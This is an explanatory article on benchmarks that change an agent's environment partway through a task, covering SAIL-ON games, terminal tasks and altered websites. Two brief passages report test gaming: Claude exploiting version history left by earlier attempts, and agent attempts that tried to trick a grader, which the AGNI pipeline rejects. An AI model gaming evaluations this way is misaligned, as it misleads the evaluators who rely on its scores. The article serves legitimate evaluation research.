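# Testing whether AI agents adapt when their environment changes partway through a task

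## What it means to change an environment during a task

An AI agent is a computer program that works towards a goal over many steps. It usually relies on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to read the result of each action and choose the next, such as running a command, opening a web page, querying a database or making a move in a game. Researchers measure how well agents do this with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. Most benchmarks keep the environment fixed while the agent works. A smaller group changes something partway through, such as what a tool returns or which move scores points, and measures whether the agent notices and still finishes the task.

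The environment is everything the agent acts on and gets responses from, including tools, files, web pages, game rules and any other state. An episode is one continuous run of an agent, starting from the first instruction, and can contain one or more tasks. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), for example, an episode consists of a task and a sequence of cases, and the rules that determine the right action can change between cases.

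The harness is the software between the model and the environment that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and model together. This matters for tests of adaptation because a harness that deletes old tool results to save space also deletes evidence that the environment used to be different. The model may then fail largely because of the harness.

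### Why a fixed environment hides the skill

The same guide recommends starting every attempt at a task from a clean environment, because leftovers from earlier attempts distort scores. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by previous attempts. The advice is sound for most purposes, including tests that change the environment deliberately, since their designers want that change to be the only difference between runs.

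But a fixed environment doesn't test whether an agent would notice a change. Suppose one agent works out how the tools behave in its first few steps and never checks again, while another agent on the same task keeps checking. Because nothing changes, the first agent stays right and finishes sooner. The benchmark gives both full marks, or ranks the first one higher if it counts steps.

Suppose an agent chooses the option with the highest average success so far. Option A has worked 50 times out of 50, and option B works 60% of the time. If A then stops working altogether, it must fail 34 times in a row before its average drops below 60% and the agent switches to B. Giving recent results more weight would shorten this delay, but it could lower the agent's score on a test that never changes, because the agent would also switch after unlucky results.

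Fixed tests also let agents rely on what they already know. Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *ScrambleToolBench*, argue that existing tool benchmarks keep conventional names such as "read_file", so a model can rely on its training and has little need to watch what the tool does. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, object to the wider assumption of what they call a "clean interface", with stable rules, reliable tools and one explicit measure of success. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, provide some direct evidence that ordinary scores are a poor guide to how well agents adapt. They found that models with higher scores on unaltered command-line tasks did not reliably keep their lead once the researchers invalidated something that a successful solution relied on.

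### The change point

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, a survey, give a compact notation for one step of an agent's work. The agent calls a tool $d$ with arguments $u$ while the environment is in state $s$. The environment returns feedback $f$ and moves to a new state $s'$:

$$\text{Exec}(d, u; s) \rightarrow (f, s')$$

A change, in the simplest case, means that the environment follows one version of this rule before some step $t^*$ and another version from then on:

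$$(f_t, s_{t+1}) = \begin{cases} \text{Exec}_{0}(d_t, u_t; s_t) & \text{if } t < t^* \\ \text{Exec}_{1}(d_t, u_t; s_t) & \text{if } t \ge t^* \end{cases}$$

The step $t^*$ is the change point. Researchers also call the change a perturbation, a novelty, a drift or a shift. Some changes alter the state but not the rule. For example, the price of a flight jumps at $t^*$, but searching and booking work as before. The agent's own actions also alter the state, but an alteration counts as a change only if the test designer caused it.

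The agent never sees $\text{Exec}$ or $s$ directly, only the current feedback and whatever it has kept from earlier feedback. A silent change is unannounced, so the agent can learn of it only if the new feedback conflicts with something it already has or can look up.

When the environment changes during a task, the goal stays the same. By contrast, in *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025), a simulated customer switches to a new goal mid-conversation, often with an explicit signal, while the tools keep working as before.

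### An invented example: the inventory tool

In a hypothetical case, a warehouse agent has to check the stock of eight products and reorder any that have fewer than 100 units, ordering enough to bring each back to 300. One tool returns a product's stock as a number without a unit, and another shows a log of deliveries and sales in single units. For the first five calls, the stock tool counts single units, and it returns 360 for the first product. From the sixth call on, it counts boxes of twelve, but the agent isn't told about the change. The sixth product has 240 units in stock, so the tool returns 20.

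Under the old rule, 20 is an ordinary answer, and no error message appears. An agent that looks only at this number cannot tell that anything has changed.

The transcript, the full record of what the agent read, wrote and did, could continue in several ways. In the simplest failure, the agent writes "20 units, below 100" and orders 280, which leaves 520 units of product six on the shelf. It then repeats the mistake with the seventh product. Psychologists and some benchmark designers call this perseveration, which means continuing with a choice that was right before the change but is now wrong.

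Another agent opens the log before ordering. It sees that 240 units arrived yesterday and that nobody has bought any since, and it writes that this does not match the reported stock of 20. This agent has noticed the change, meaning it has registered that the environment no longer behaves as it did or as expected. An agent can notice a change and still explain it wrongly. It may conclude that 220 units have gone missing, report a theft and order 280 replacements. Or it may suspect a glitch, call the tool three more times, get 20 each time and accept the figure. Either misreading leaves the warehouse with the same surplus as when the agent notices nothing.

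A recovering agent goes further by revising its strategy and completing the original task after the change. It divides 240 by 20, gets 12, and guesses that the tool now counts boxes. To check, it queries the first product again and gets 30 instead of the earlier 360. It then multiplies the remaining readings by 12, places no order for product six, and finishes the list correctly.

To measure adaptation in this example, the designer needs runs to compare. A clean run is the same task with the stock tool counting single units from start to finish. If the agent succeeds in 90 of 100 clean runs and 50 of 100 changed ones, its adaptation gap is 40 percentage points. In a disclosed condition, the agent faces the changed task, but its instructions mention the switch to boxes. A no-change control continues from the same starting history past the sixth call, with the tool still counting single units.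 This control detects false alarms, in which the agent acts on a change that never occurred. For example, if product seven really does hold 20 units but the agent suspects a switch and multiplies by twelve, it leaves a nearly empty shelf unfilled.

### What a designer has to decide

The inventory test rests on a handful of decisions, and published tests differ on every one of them.

The designer first chooses what to change, such as a tool's behaviour, the layout of a page, a rule of a game or a fact about the state of the world. Singh and colleagues sort changes by their effect on the agent: what it observes, how it can act, what it is permitted to do, and how the environment responds. In one of their examples, a folder that a solution assumes is writable becomes read-only. That change tests nothing if the agent was never going to write to the folder, so Singh and colleagues start from solutions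 that have worked, list the assumptions behind them, and break one. The rules for building *AdaExploreBench* allow only plausible changes that shift the best action moderately.

The easiest way to time a change is to make it at a fixed step, but agents work at different speeds, and a fast one may finish before the change happens. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka built a grid game in which the agent collects keys and leaves through a door. Every 25 steps, the conditions can shift, which alters how reliably actions work and how much energy they use. Every 50 steps, the game can teleport the agent, and at step 100 the agent's movement and sensing can get worse. On the smallest grid, GPT-5 mini took an average of 23.2 steps in the games it won, so some of those wins must have come before the first shift at step 25. Across all grid sizes, the four stronger models averaged between 23 and 85 steps per win,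 so a typical win probably came before the change at step 100.

A triggering condition avoids this problem. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a condition and an effect to each task. When the state of the environment and the time or place meet the condition, the effect alters the state or the available tools. In the paper's opening example, prices change while an agent is looking for the cheapest flight, so the flight it had chosen may no longer be the right one. Agents that take the expected route meet the change at a comparable point in their work, but an agent with an unusual plan may never trigger it.

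A third possibility is to make the change between tasks. Toh and colleagues give the agent a series of tasks in one episode, with tools whose names are meaningless codes, and reassign some of the codes after a task ends. The agent keeps its history, so it starts the next task with partly outdated knowledge. Singh and colleagues alter the environment before the run starts and leave it that way, so it violates the agent's prior expectations.

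Tests also differ in how much they tell the agent about the change. The inventory tool changes silently, which is one extreme, and full disclosure is the other. Some tests fall in between. In the test phase of *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), the agent reads in its instructions that the environment will start in its normal state and "at some point" move to a changed one, so it knows a change is coming but has to find out when it happens and what it is. In the grid game of Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, the log that the agent reads can contain the entry "ENV SHIFT", which reveals when the change happens but not what changed. A success rate from either test is weak evidence of whether the agent would have suspected a change without being told about it.

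The right response to a change depends on whether the change lasts. Toh and colleagues test both lasting and temporary changes. They reassign tool codes, which makes the old knowledge permanently wrong, so the agent should work out the new assignment. They also make valid calls fail at random with a timeout message. The tool itself has not changed, so the agent should try again. An agent that treats every failure as a lasting change will throw away correct knowledge, and one that treats every failure as temporary will keep retrying calls that cannot succeed. Including both is a strength of the benchmark, because an agent cannot do well by treating every failure the same way.

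Last, the designer must determine whether the task can still be done. If it can't, failing to complete it shows nothing about adaptation. Anthropic advises writing a reference solution for every task, and warns that when a leading model scores zero over many attempts, the task is usually at fault. Singh and colleagues are stricter, keeping an altered task only if the original reference solution fails, a revised one succeeds, and a strong model solves the altered task at least once in several attempts. Hui and colleagues deliberately keep some impossible tasks, which the agent passes by recognising that no route remains and telling the user so. These tasks are useful, but they reward stopping while the others reward persistence, so an average over both kinds can hide which of the two an agent is good at.

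Researchers have combined these choices in four main ways. Some build games in which the agent must also report that a change has happened. Others run the same terminal or website task with and without an alteration and compare the results. Others let the agent get used to something during the episode, such as a sorting rule, a favoured tool or a set of unfamiliar commands, and then change it. The rest introduce an event that breaks a plan the agent is already carrying out. Researchers disagree about whether a test can measure noticing a change separately from recovering from it, what besides poor adaptation can lower a score, and how well a score predicts performance under other changes and in real use.

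## Games that ask the agent to report a change

One way to test adaptation is to score whether the agent notices a change separately from how it responds, usually by having it raise an alarm when it believes something has changed. Much of this work came out of a programme run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defines novelty as any situation that violates an agent's stated or unstated assumptions about the environment, other agents or how they interact. The programme began in November 2019 and was to run until 2023, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020), and DARPA has since marked it as complete. The agents predate the current generation of language-model agents. Many were hand-written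 programs or reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error from rewards, so their scores are now of historical interest. The test designs still matter because later benchmarks use parts of them.

DARPA objected to researchers testing their systems on changes they had invented themselves, so it split the work. For each game, one team wrote software to generate changes, other teams built agents without knowing what the changes would be, and a government team checked the results. Agents had to react as soon as a change appeared, with no break for retraining.

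### Monopoly with altered rules

In Monopoly, four players roll dice to move around a board, buy properties and charge each other rent until only one still has money. A player who owns every property of one colour can build on them, which raises the rent steeply. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes GNOME, a Monopoly simulator that can alter the game in hundreds of ways and that they demonstrated in 2020. Attribute changes alter something that already exists, such as a property's rent or colour. Class changes add something new, such as a third die or a new kind of building. Representation changes rearrange the game, for example by scrambling the order of the properties.

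A change that looks minor can matter a great deal. Boardwalk and Park Place are the only blue properties, so a player normally needs both before building on either. If Boardwalk turns lime green, a colour that nothing else on the board has, its owner can build on it at once, and so can the owner of Park Place on theirs. If both turn lime green, the players' options don't change. Less obviously, extra dice make a player less likely to land on several properties of the same colour in a row, which lowers the income from owning a colour group.

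In the programme's evaluation, a trial consisted of 100 games against three simple computer players. Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, whose agent took part, write in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) that the evaluators introduced one change "during one of the 100 games" and kept it for the rest. This could mean that the change arrived partway through a game or at its start. Either way, the agent had many later games in which to work out what was different.

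### Angry Birds and grid worlds

*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) tests agents in a research copy of Angry Birds, a game in which the player destroys pigs by firing birds from a slingshot. It combines eight changes, such as inverted gravity or a slingshot on the opposite side, with five physical situations, such as rolling or sliding an object into a target. Each of the 40 combinations has its own set of trials. A trial starts with 1 to 40 normal levels, followed by 40 changed ones, so the change arrives between levels. The exception is a storm that starts inside each changed level, after the first bird dies. Gamage and colleagues designed the changed levels so that the solution to the normal ones fails, which means an agent cannot pass by ignoring the change.

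Two other tests take place in simple worlds made of square cells. In *NovGrid*, by Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022), an agent might learn over many attempts that one key opens a door, until a different key starts to work instead. The switch happens at the start of an attempt that the experimenter chooses. *NovelGym*, by Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024), uses a world inspired by Minecraft, where the agent gathers materials to build a pogo stick. The experimenters train the agent until it succeeds reliably, introduce a change, measure how much its performance drops, and then let it train again in the altered world. This change comes between phases of training, so it is even further from a change in the middle of a task. Neither test scores the agent for reporting a change, and Balloch and colleagues leave detection measures to future work.

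### Scoring the alarm and the play

In Monopoly and the Angry Birds test, evaluators count a trial as correctly detected only if the agent raises an alarm after the change and raised none before it. Let $FP_t$ be the number of false alarms in trial $t$ and $TP_t$ the number of correct ones. Then $c_t = 1$ if $FP_t = 0$ and $TP_t > 0$, and $c_t = 0$ otherwise. Over a set of trials $T$, the share of correctly detected trials is

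$$\text{CDT} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} c_t$$

The detection delay counts the changed games or levels up to and including the one in which the agent first raises the alarm, written $d_t$. It averages only over correctly detected trials, so the best possible value is 1:

$$\text{DD} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} c_t d_t}{\sum_{t \in T} c_t}$$

Reaction performance, a measure of how well the agent plays after the change, is the agent's win rate after the change divided by the baseline agent's win rate before it:

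$$\text{NRP} = \frac{W^{\text{agent}}_{\text{after}}}{W^{\text{baseline}}_{\text{before}}}$$

Goel and colleagues instead compare the agent with its own earlier self. The immediate impact is the drop in success rate before the agent has had time to adapt:

$$I = S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{immediately after}}$$

Adapted performance, $S_{\text{post}}$, is the success rate once further training in the changed world has met a preset stopping criterion. Goel and colleagues also record how long the agent takes to meet that criterion.

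Suppose three agents each play four Monopoly trials of ten games, with a change at the start of game six. Each agent wins 16 of its 20 games before the change, and the baseline player wins 5 of 20. The "watcher" raises an alarm in game six of the first trial, in game eight of the second, wrongly in game four of the third, and never in the fourth. It wins 1 of the 4 games played immediately after the change, 8 of all 20 games after the change, and 4 of the 8 final games (games nine and ten of each trial). The "alarmist" makes the same moves and gets the same results but raises an alarm in every game. The "silent adapter" never raises an alarm. It wins 2 of the 4 games immediately after the change, 14 of all 20 after the change, and 6 of the 8 final games. Because nobody retrains these agents, the last two games of each trial serve as the measure of adapted performance.

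| Measure | Watcher | Alarmist | Silent adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly detected trials | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0/4 = 0 | 0/4 = 0 |
| Detection delay | (1 + 3)/2 = 2 games | undefined | undefined |
| Reaction performance | 0.40/0.25 = 1.6 | 0.40/0.25 = 1.6 | 0.70/0.25 = 2.8 |
| Immediate impact | 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55 | 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Adapted performance | 4/8 = 0.50 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 6/8 = 0.75 |

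Without the rule about earlier false alarms, the alarmist would have detected all four changes with the best possible delay. But the rule also gives the alarmist the same detection score as an agent that never raises an alarm, although the two have opposite faults. Telling them apart requires reporting the number of false alarms as well.

Reaction performance can also mislead because it mixes an agent's general strength with its ability to adapt. The watcher's win rate fell from 80% to 40%, an adaptation gap of 40 percentage points, yet its score of 1.6 looks good because the baseline player was weak.

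### Detection and winning came apart in Monopoly

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent recorded the rents, dice probabilities and other values it expected, and compared them with what it observed. The simulator supplied some of these values directly, so noticing a new rent could be as simple as comparing two numbers. The agent correctly detected 75% to 90% of attribute changes, but only 40% to 48% of class changes and 32% to 52% of representation changes.

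Before any change, the agent won 76.5% of its games. On the hardest representation changes, it correctly detected only 32% but still won 81.6% of its games. On the hardest class changes, it detected 48% but won only 28.9% of its games. The strongest competing agent detected half as many of those class changes but won 43.2% of its games. Ranking the two agents by detection alone on these changes would put the one that won fewer games first.

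The win rates are also hard to interpret. The three opponents played by fixed rules on the same altered board, so a change that hurt them more than the agent would raise the agent's win rate even if the agent didn't adapt. The labels "easy", "medium" and "hard" don't resolve this. According to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023), they refer to how difficult a change is to detect and accommodate, but Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent won more often after hard representation changes than after easy ones.

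### People against agents in Angry Birds

Gamage and colleagues ran their test under two conditions. In the informed condition, the agent was told when the change began and only had to adapt. In the uninformed condition, it also had to detect the change. They also recruited 47 volunteers, none of them experienced players. The table shows selected results, with scores averaged over the eight changes. The final pass rate covers the last 20 of the 40 changed levels for agents, and the last two of four for people.

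| Player | Knew when the change began | Correctly detected trials | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | no | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Datalab (hand-written rules) | no | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Eagle's Wing (hand-written rules) | no | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Pig Shooter (always aims at pigs) | no | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Random shots | no | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| DQN Offline (stops learning before the test) | yes | – | 0.15 |
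| DQN Adapt (adapts during the test) | yes | – | 0.44 |
| Relational Adapt (adapts during the test) | yes | – | 0.44 |

People usually noticed the change in the first changed level, with an average delay of 1.07 levels. Among the agents, Pig Shooter had the shortest delay, about five levels, although it detected the fewest changes. The delay counts only successful detections, so an agent that detects only the obvious changes can have a short delay. The random player did better at detection than Pig Shooter because these agents' detectors watched for shifts in the pass rate, which random play produces by luck.

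Gamage and colleagues never ran the same agent both with and without knowledge of the change, so the difference in pass rate between the uninformed rows (about 0.1) and the informed rows (0.44) doesn't show that this knowledge helped. DQN Offline knew when the change began but couldn't use the information, and it did about as well as the hand-written agents that didn't know. Most of the difference probably came from the ability to adapt. Later tests with language models separate the two effects by running the same agent with and without the information.

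The gap between people and agents also needs careful interpretation because the two groups were tested under different conditions. The volunteers had to state after every level whether they had noticed anything new, which prompted them to look for changes. They also played at most four normal levels before the change, compared with up to 40 for an agent, so they had fewer chances to raise a false alarm. But the agents had ten times as many changed levels in which to adapt, yet only two of them overtook people, and only on the change that gave wooden objects magnetic properties.

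Nearly every agent scored zero when the slingshot moved or gravity inverted. For the agents that otherwise adapted, Gamage and colleagues attribute this to the aiming tool that came with the test. These agents kept using the tool, which computes shots for the normal game. Excluding those two changes, DQN Adapt's final pass rate is 0.58 and people's is 0.80, which narrows the gap from 40 percentage points to 22.

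### What the grid worlds add

Balloch and colleagues trained a standard reinforcement learner for 500,000 steps, or just under 2,000 attempts, then changed which key opened the door. One attempt after the change, its average reward was 0.22. It needed roughly 300,000 more steps to settle at about 0.8, below its earlier level. They present this as a lower bound for agents with a special means of adapting, since this one could only keep learning as before.

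The fence change in the pogo-stick world shows why time to adapt should be scored separately. In this change, a fence surrounds the trees that the agent needs material from. One agent combined a planner with a learning component that starts when a planned action fails. Its success rate fell by 38 percentage points at first, and it needed about 69,000 steps to adapt. A pure learner with the same mechanism for encouraging exploration lost all 100 points and needed about 854,000 steps. Their final success rates were 96% and 93%, so adapted performance alone would not show the twelvefold difference in speed. When the crafting table caught fire, the plain learner adapted fastest, in about 127,000 steps against 252,000 or more for the planning agents, although Goel and colleagues conclude that the planning agents adapted faster to every change.

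A change can also make the task easier. Goel and colleagues added a chest that held everything the agent needed. The planning agent never reacted and kept following its old plan, which still worked. The missed shortcut could not show up in its success rate, but it would have counted as a miss in a detection score.

### The case against scoring an alarm

An explicit alarm suits an agent with a built-in detector. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' Monopoly agent already stored a list of expected values, so it could raise an alarm when an observation didn't match. A general-purpose language model has no such list unless someone adds it to the harness, and it may adapt without reporting anything. In the warehouse example, a model could order the right quantities without mentioning that the tool had changed, and the SAIL-ON rule would give it zero for detection. Asking the model to report changes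 would solve this, but it would also tell the model to expect a change, which alters what the test measures.

People can also adapt to a change without noticing it. In one of the Angry Birds combinations, an upward air current became stronger, and players had only to adjust their aim slightly. Gamage and colleagues found that how well the volunteers adapted did not depend on whether they had reported the change. They found this in only one of the 40 combinations, so it doesn't show that adapting without noticing is common.

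Gamage and colleagues also admit that their design makes detection trivial. The old solution always stops working, so an agent can detect the change by noticing when that solution starts to fail. They suggest separate trials in which the old solution still works after the change, but they left these out because they consider adaptation more important.

A designer also has to decide whether to count an alarm as correct when it responds to something that is new to the agent but has not changed. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that always crossed a room from left to right, and then disabled the goal. Their detector often raised the alarm too early, when the agent first saw the far side of a door that had not changed. When they trained the agent from both sides of the room, the detector's accuracy rose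 from 0.49 to 0.91.

### The reply, and what later tests kept

Defenders of a separate detection score point out that adapting is sometimes the wrong response. Zollicoffer and colleagues note that when a robot works near people, or an agent controls money, it may be safer to stop and let an operator decide. An agent that recognises it can't handle the situation is then useful even if it never finishes the task. They also argue that an agent must detect a change before it can either stop or adapt. The air-current result is evidence against this claim if detecting a change means being able to report it. The claim holds only in a weaker sense, in which any adjustment to new feedback counts as detection.

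In *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023), a simulated fighter jet must destroy a guarded ammunition store, and the range of the defenders' missiles may suddenly increase. The agent flying the jet scores 1 for destroying the store without losses, 0.5 for breaking off the mission safely, and 0 for losing the jet or running out of time. The paper treats a safe retreat as evidence that the agent detected the change, so the agent doesn't have to report it separately. However, an agent that always retreats would score 0.5 every time without detecting anything.

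That rule is the strongest part of the SAIL-ON approach. Zollicoffer and colleagues compared their detector with an older one on a simulated pole-balancing task. When they increased the damping, the older detector reacted after an average of 1.7 steps and theirs after 25. But the older one had a false-positive rate of 68% on the unaltered task, compared with 1% or less for theirs. Comparing only the delays would favor the older detector, even though it raises too many false alarms for most uses.

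Tests of language-model agents have kept parts of this approach. Toh and colleagues' scrambled tools follow the pattern of a trial, and the world-model benchmark still requires the agent to work out when the change happens. Hui and colleagues require a report only on their impossible tasks. Most of the newer tests, including Singh and colleagues' command-line tasks, have dropped the separate alarm and measure whether the agent completes the task. They have also largely dropped the penalty for false alarms, which leaves a gap in their controls.

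## Matched runs with and without a change in terminals and websites

When there is no alarm to score, a designer can prepare two versions of a task with the same instructions and grader, and alter the environment in only one. The drop in success from the unaltered version to the altered one measures how well the agent adapts. Because nothing else differs, any drop too large to be explained by chance must come from the alteration.

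Singh and colleagues put this formally for tasks in a terminal, where the agent works by typing commands. A task consists of an instruction $I$, an environment $E$ and a grader $G$, which is a script that checks the outcome. The altered version replaces only the environment:

$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{clean}} = (I, E, G), \qquad \mathcal{T}_{\text{changed}} = (I, E', G)$$

The adaptation gap is the difference between the success rates on the two versions:

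$$\Delta_{\text{adapt}} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{changed}}$$

The agent may recover in any way that still completes the original task. Choosing the changed environment $E'$ is the hard part for the designer.

### Finding an assumption to break

To avoid alterations that no agent would meet or that make the task impossible, Singh and colleagues start from solutions that already work. Their pipeline, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in every role:

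1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails, because a score of zero can't fall any further.
2. GPT-5.5 then reads the attempts, marked as passes or failures, together with a reference solution. It lists the assumptions that they rely on but the instructions don't guarantee, such as a command behaving in its usual way. For each one, it cites evidence and describes what an agent would have to notice if the assumption were false.
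3. It proposes alterations that would break these assumptions, five for each applicable category of change, and removes duplicates and proposals that are impractical or unlikely to affect the agent.
4. It builds the altered environment and writes a new reference solution for it. If either doesn't work, it gets one chance to repair them.
5. AGNI keeps the alteration only if the new reference solution passes, the old one fails, and GPT-5.5 passes at least once in eight fresh attempts without being told what changed.
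6. GPT-5.5 reads the fresh attempts. Every successful one must show the agent dealing with the alteration, and AGNI rejects the task if any attempt, even a failed one, tried to trick the grader.

In one of the original tasks, the agent counts the log-file lines that contain ERROR, WARNING or INFO. The usual solution is to search the files with the command `grep`, which works because the files store text as UTF-8, a common format. AGNI stores the same text as UTF-16, which puts an extra zero byte between the letters, so `grep` reports zero matches and no error. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zero counts as suspicious, inspected the raw bytes, decoded the files and reported the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. In another, GPT-5.5 also treated the zero counts as suspicious, but it repeated the search and concluded that the words were absent. Singh and colleagues chose these two runs as illustrations,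 so the runs don't show which model handles the change better in general.

Other changes are easier to spot. One task requires a background server, which most solutions start with the `nohup` command. AGNI puts a script in front of `nohup` that blocks the launch and returns "Operation not permitted". Starting the server directly still works.

### The change is there from the first step

In both examples, the environment is already different when the agent starts, so the change point $t^*$ is the first step. Singh and colleagues describe assumptions as failing during execution, but this is accurate only in the sense that the agent discovers the problem when a command doesn't work as expected.

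This matters because nothing the agent saw earlier in the run conflicts with what it sees now. Its expectations about log files or `nohup` come from training. The equivalent in the warehouse would be a stock tool that counted boxes from the first call. The agent could still compare the stock figure with the delivery log, but it could not query the first product again and find that the number had dropped from 360 to 30. AGNI therefore tests whether an agent can cope with an environment that breaks a convention, rather than whether it can revise something it learned a few steps ago.

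With this arrangement, a fast agent can't finish before the change happens. The clean run is also a true no-change control, since the two runs share no history except the instructions. The setup resembles a common situation at work, where someone edits a configuration file overnight and the agent finds the change in the morning.

### How far success fell in the terminal

Singh and colleagues built 345 pairs of clean and changed versions from three collections of terminal tasks: 140 from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. They ran seven models five times on each version in the same harness, with at most 32 turns per run. The table gives success rates in per cent on the clean version, then on the changed one.

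| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
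| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

The average adaptation gaps were 30.7, 26.0 and 16.5 percentage points, and every model did worse on the changed tasks in every collection. GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi-2.6 also swapped places in two of the three collections. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini was slightly ahead on the clean tasks (94.5% against 92.7%) but almost 13 points behind on the changed ones (61.9% against 74.7%). The same reversal happened on Terminal-Bench 2. On TB-Lite, Kimi-2.6 led on both versions, and the two models had almost the same adaptation gap.

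Singh and colleagues recommend reading the gap alongside both success rates, because a model's gap can't be larger than its clean score, however badly it adapts. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 passes only 21% of the clean tasks. Its gap of 14.3 points is close to Kimi-2.6's 12.4, but it lost two thirds of its successes, while Kimi-2.6 lost about a sixth. Singh and colleagues report that the rank reversals remain when they divide each drop by the clean score.

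Since the broken assumptions came from GPT-5.5's solutions, the other models might have been solving the tasks in ways that the alterations didn't affect. This was rare. Across models and collections, between 90.7% and 99.0% of runs on changed tasks touched the altered component, and at most 2.7% of the successful runs avoided it. (Selecting the tasks with a single model can still bias the comparison in other ways.)

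A model's reasoning effort also affects its gap. When Singh and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's effort from low to high, its success on the changed Endless Terminals tasks rose from 41.5% to 61.9% and its gap shrank from 44.0 to 32.6 points. Kimi-2.6 did best on the changed tasks at medium effort and worse at high effort. The main comparison mixes these settings. GPT-5.4-mini ran at high effort, so too little effort can't explain the reversal. Kimi-2.6 ran at its default, which is roughly medium. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran with reasoning switched off and still had the smallest gap on Endless Terminals.

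### Altered pages and controls

A website offers several places to make a change. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, built BREAKINGWEB, a benchmark of 519 task pairs on seven websites that they host themselves. They alter a site in one of four layers:

- the content it starts with, for example by adding a phishing email to an inbox;
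- the data on the server, for example by scrambling timestamps;
- the network traffic, for example by returning an error;
- the page in the browser, for example by making a button ignore clicks.

Changes to the content and the server data are in place before the page loads. Changes to the traffic and the page take effect mid-task, when the agent sends a particular request or uses a particular element. Every change must be reproducible, visible to the agent in some way, possible to work around, and similar to something that goes wrong on real websites.

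The grader checks the site's own records, not what the page displays. If the task is to mark five unread invoice emails as read, the agent must mark all five and leave every other message alone. Yin and colleagues tested six models through a harness that turns the page into text, and success rates fell by an average of 22.9 percentage points on the altered sites. Gemini-3.1-Pro had the largest drop, from 72.1% to 44.5%, and GPT-5.4-mini the smallest, from 33.1% to 15.2%. Ranking the models by drop alone would put GPT-5.4-mini first, although it lost more than half of its successes and Gemini-3.1-Pro still did best on the altered sites.

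The most tightly controlled comparison changes a single element of the page. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) has six mock websites in Russian, with 65 original tasks and 87 variants. In one task, the agent books a train for 4 October 2026. The original page has a pop-up calendar, where one click picks the day. The variant has a plain date field instead, so the agent has to convert the date into the numeric format the field expects. Of the 87 variants, 82 differ from the original in one setting, which in some cases is only a dark colour theme. Each variant is set before the run starts.

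Both versions of the page record the same event when the agent enters a date, and the grader checks these recorded events. The designers can therefore swap a control without rewriting the grader, a change that could introduce another difference between the runs. For a ticket purchase, the grader checks seven events, including the cities, the date, the fare and the payment, and an agent that gets only the fare wrong scores zero.

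Emelyanov and colleagues define a gap for each control as the success rate on the original tasks minus the success rate on their variants. The published results don't include these gaps, and the leaderboard combines originals and variants into one score. The best of the 24 combinations of model and harness passed 82.2% of the 152 tasks, but we can't tell from that score how much a changed calendar lowers an agent's success rate.

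Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the effect of each kind of alteration in *StressWeb*. They generated ten websites, including a shop, a calendar and an email service, and wrote 149 tasks for them. They divide each step of an agent's work into perceiving the page, selecting an action and carrying it out, and each alteration interferes with one of these stages. Each task runs once in a clean setting and once in each of six altered ones. The table shows the results averaged over eight models. Scores are the share of intermediate checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form, not the share of tasks completed.

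| Stage affected | Alteration | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Clean setting | 53.9% |
| Perception | Redundant text and decoy elements in the page code | 49.8% |
| Perception | Resized, rotated and shifted page elements | 45.8% |
| Execution | Clicks and text entries fail at random, 35% of the time | 46.1% |
| Execution | Pop-up windows interrupt the agent | 43.0% |
| Action selection | Some single clicks must be double clicks, and the page says so | 31.3% |
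| Action selection | Some single clicks must be double clicks, with no notice | 26.2% |

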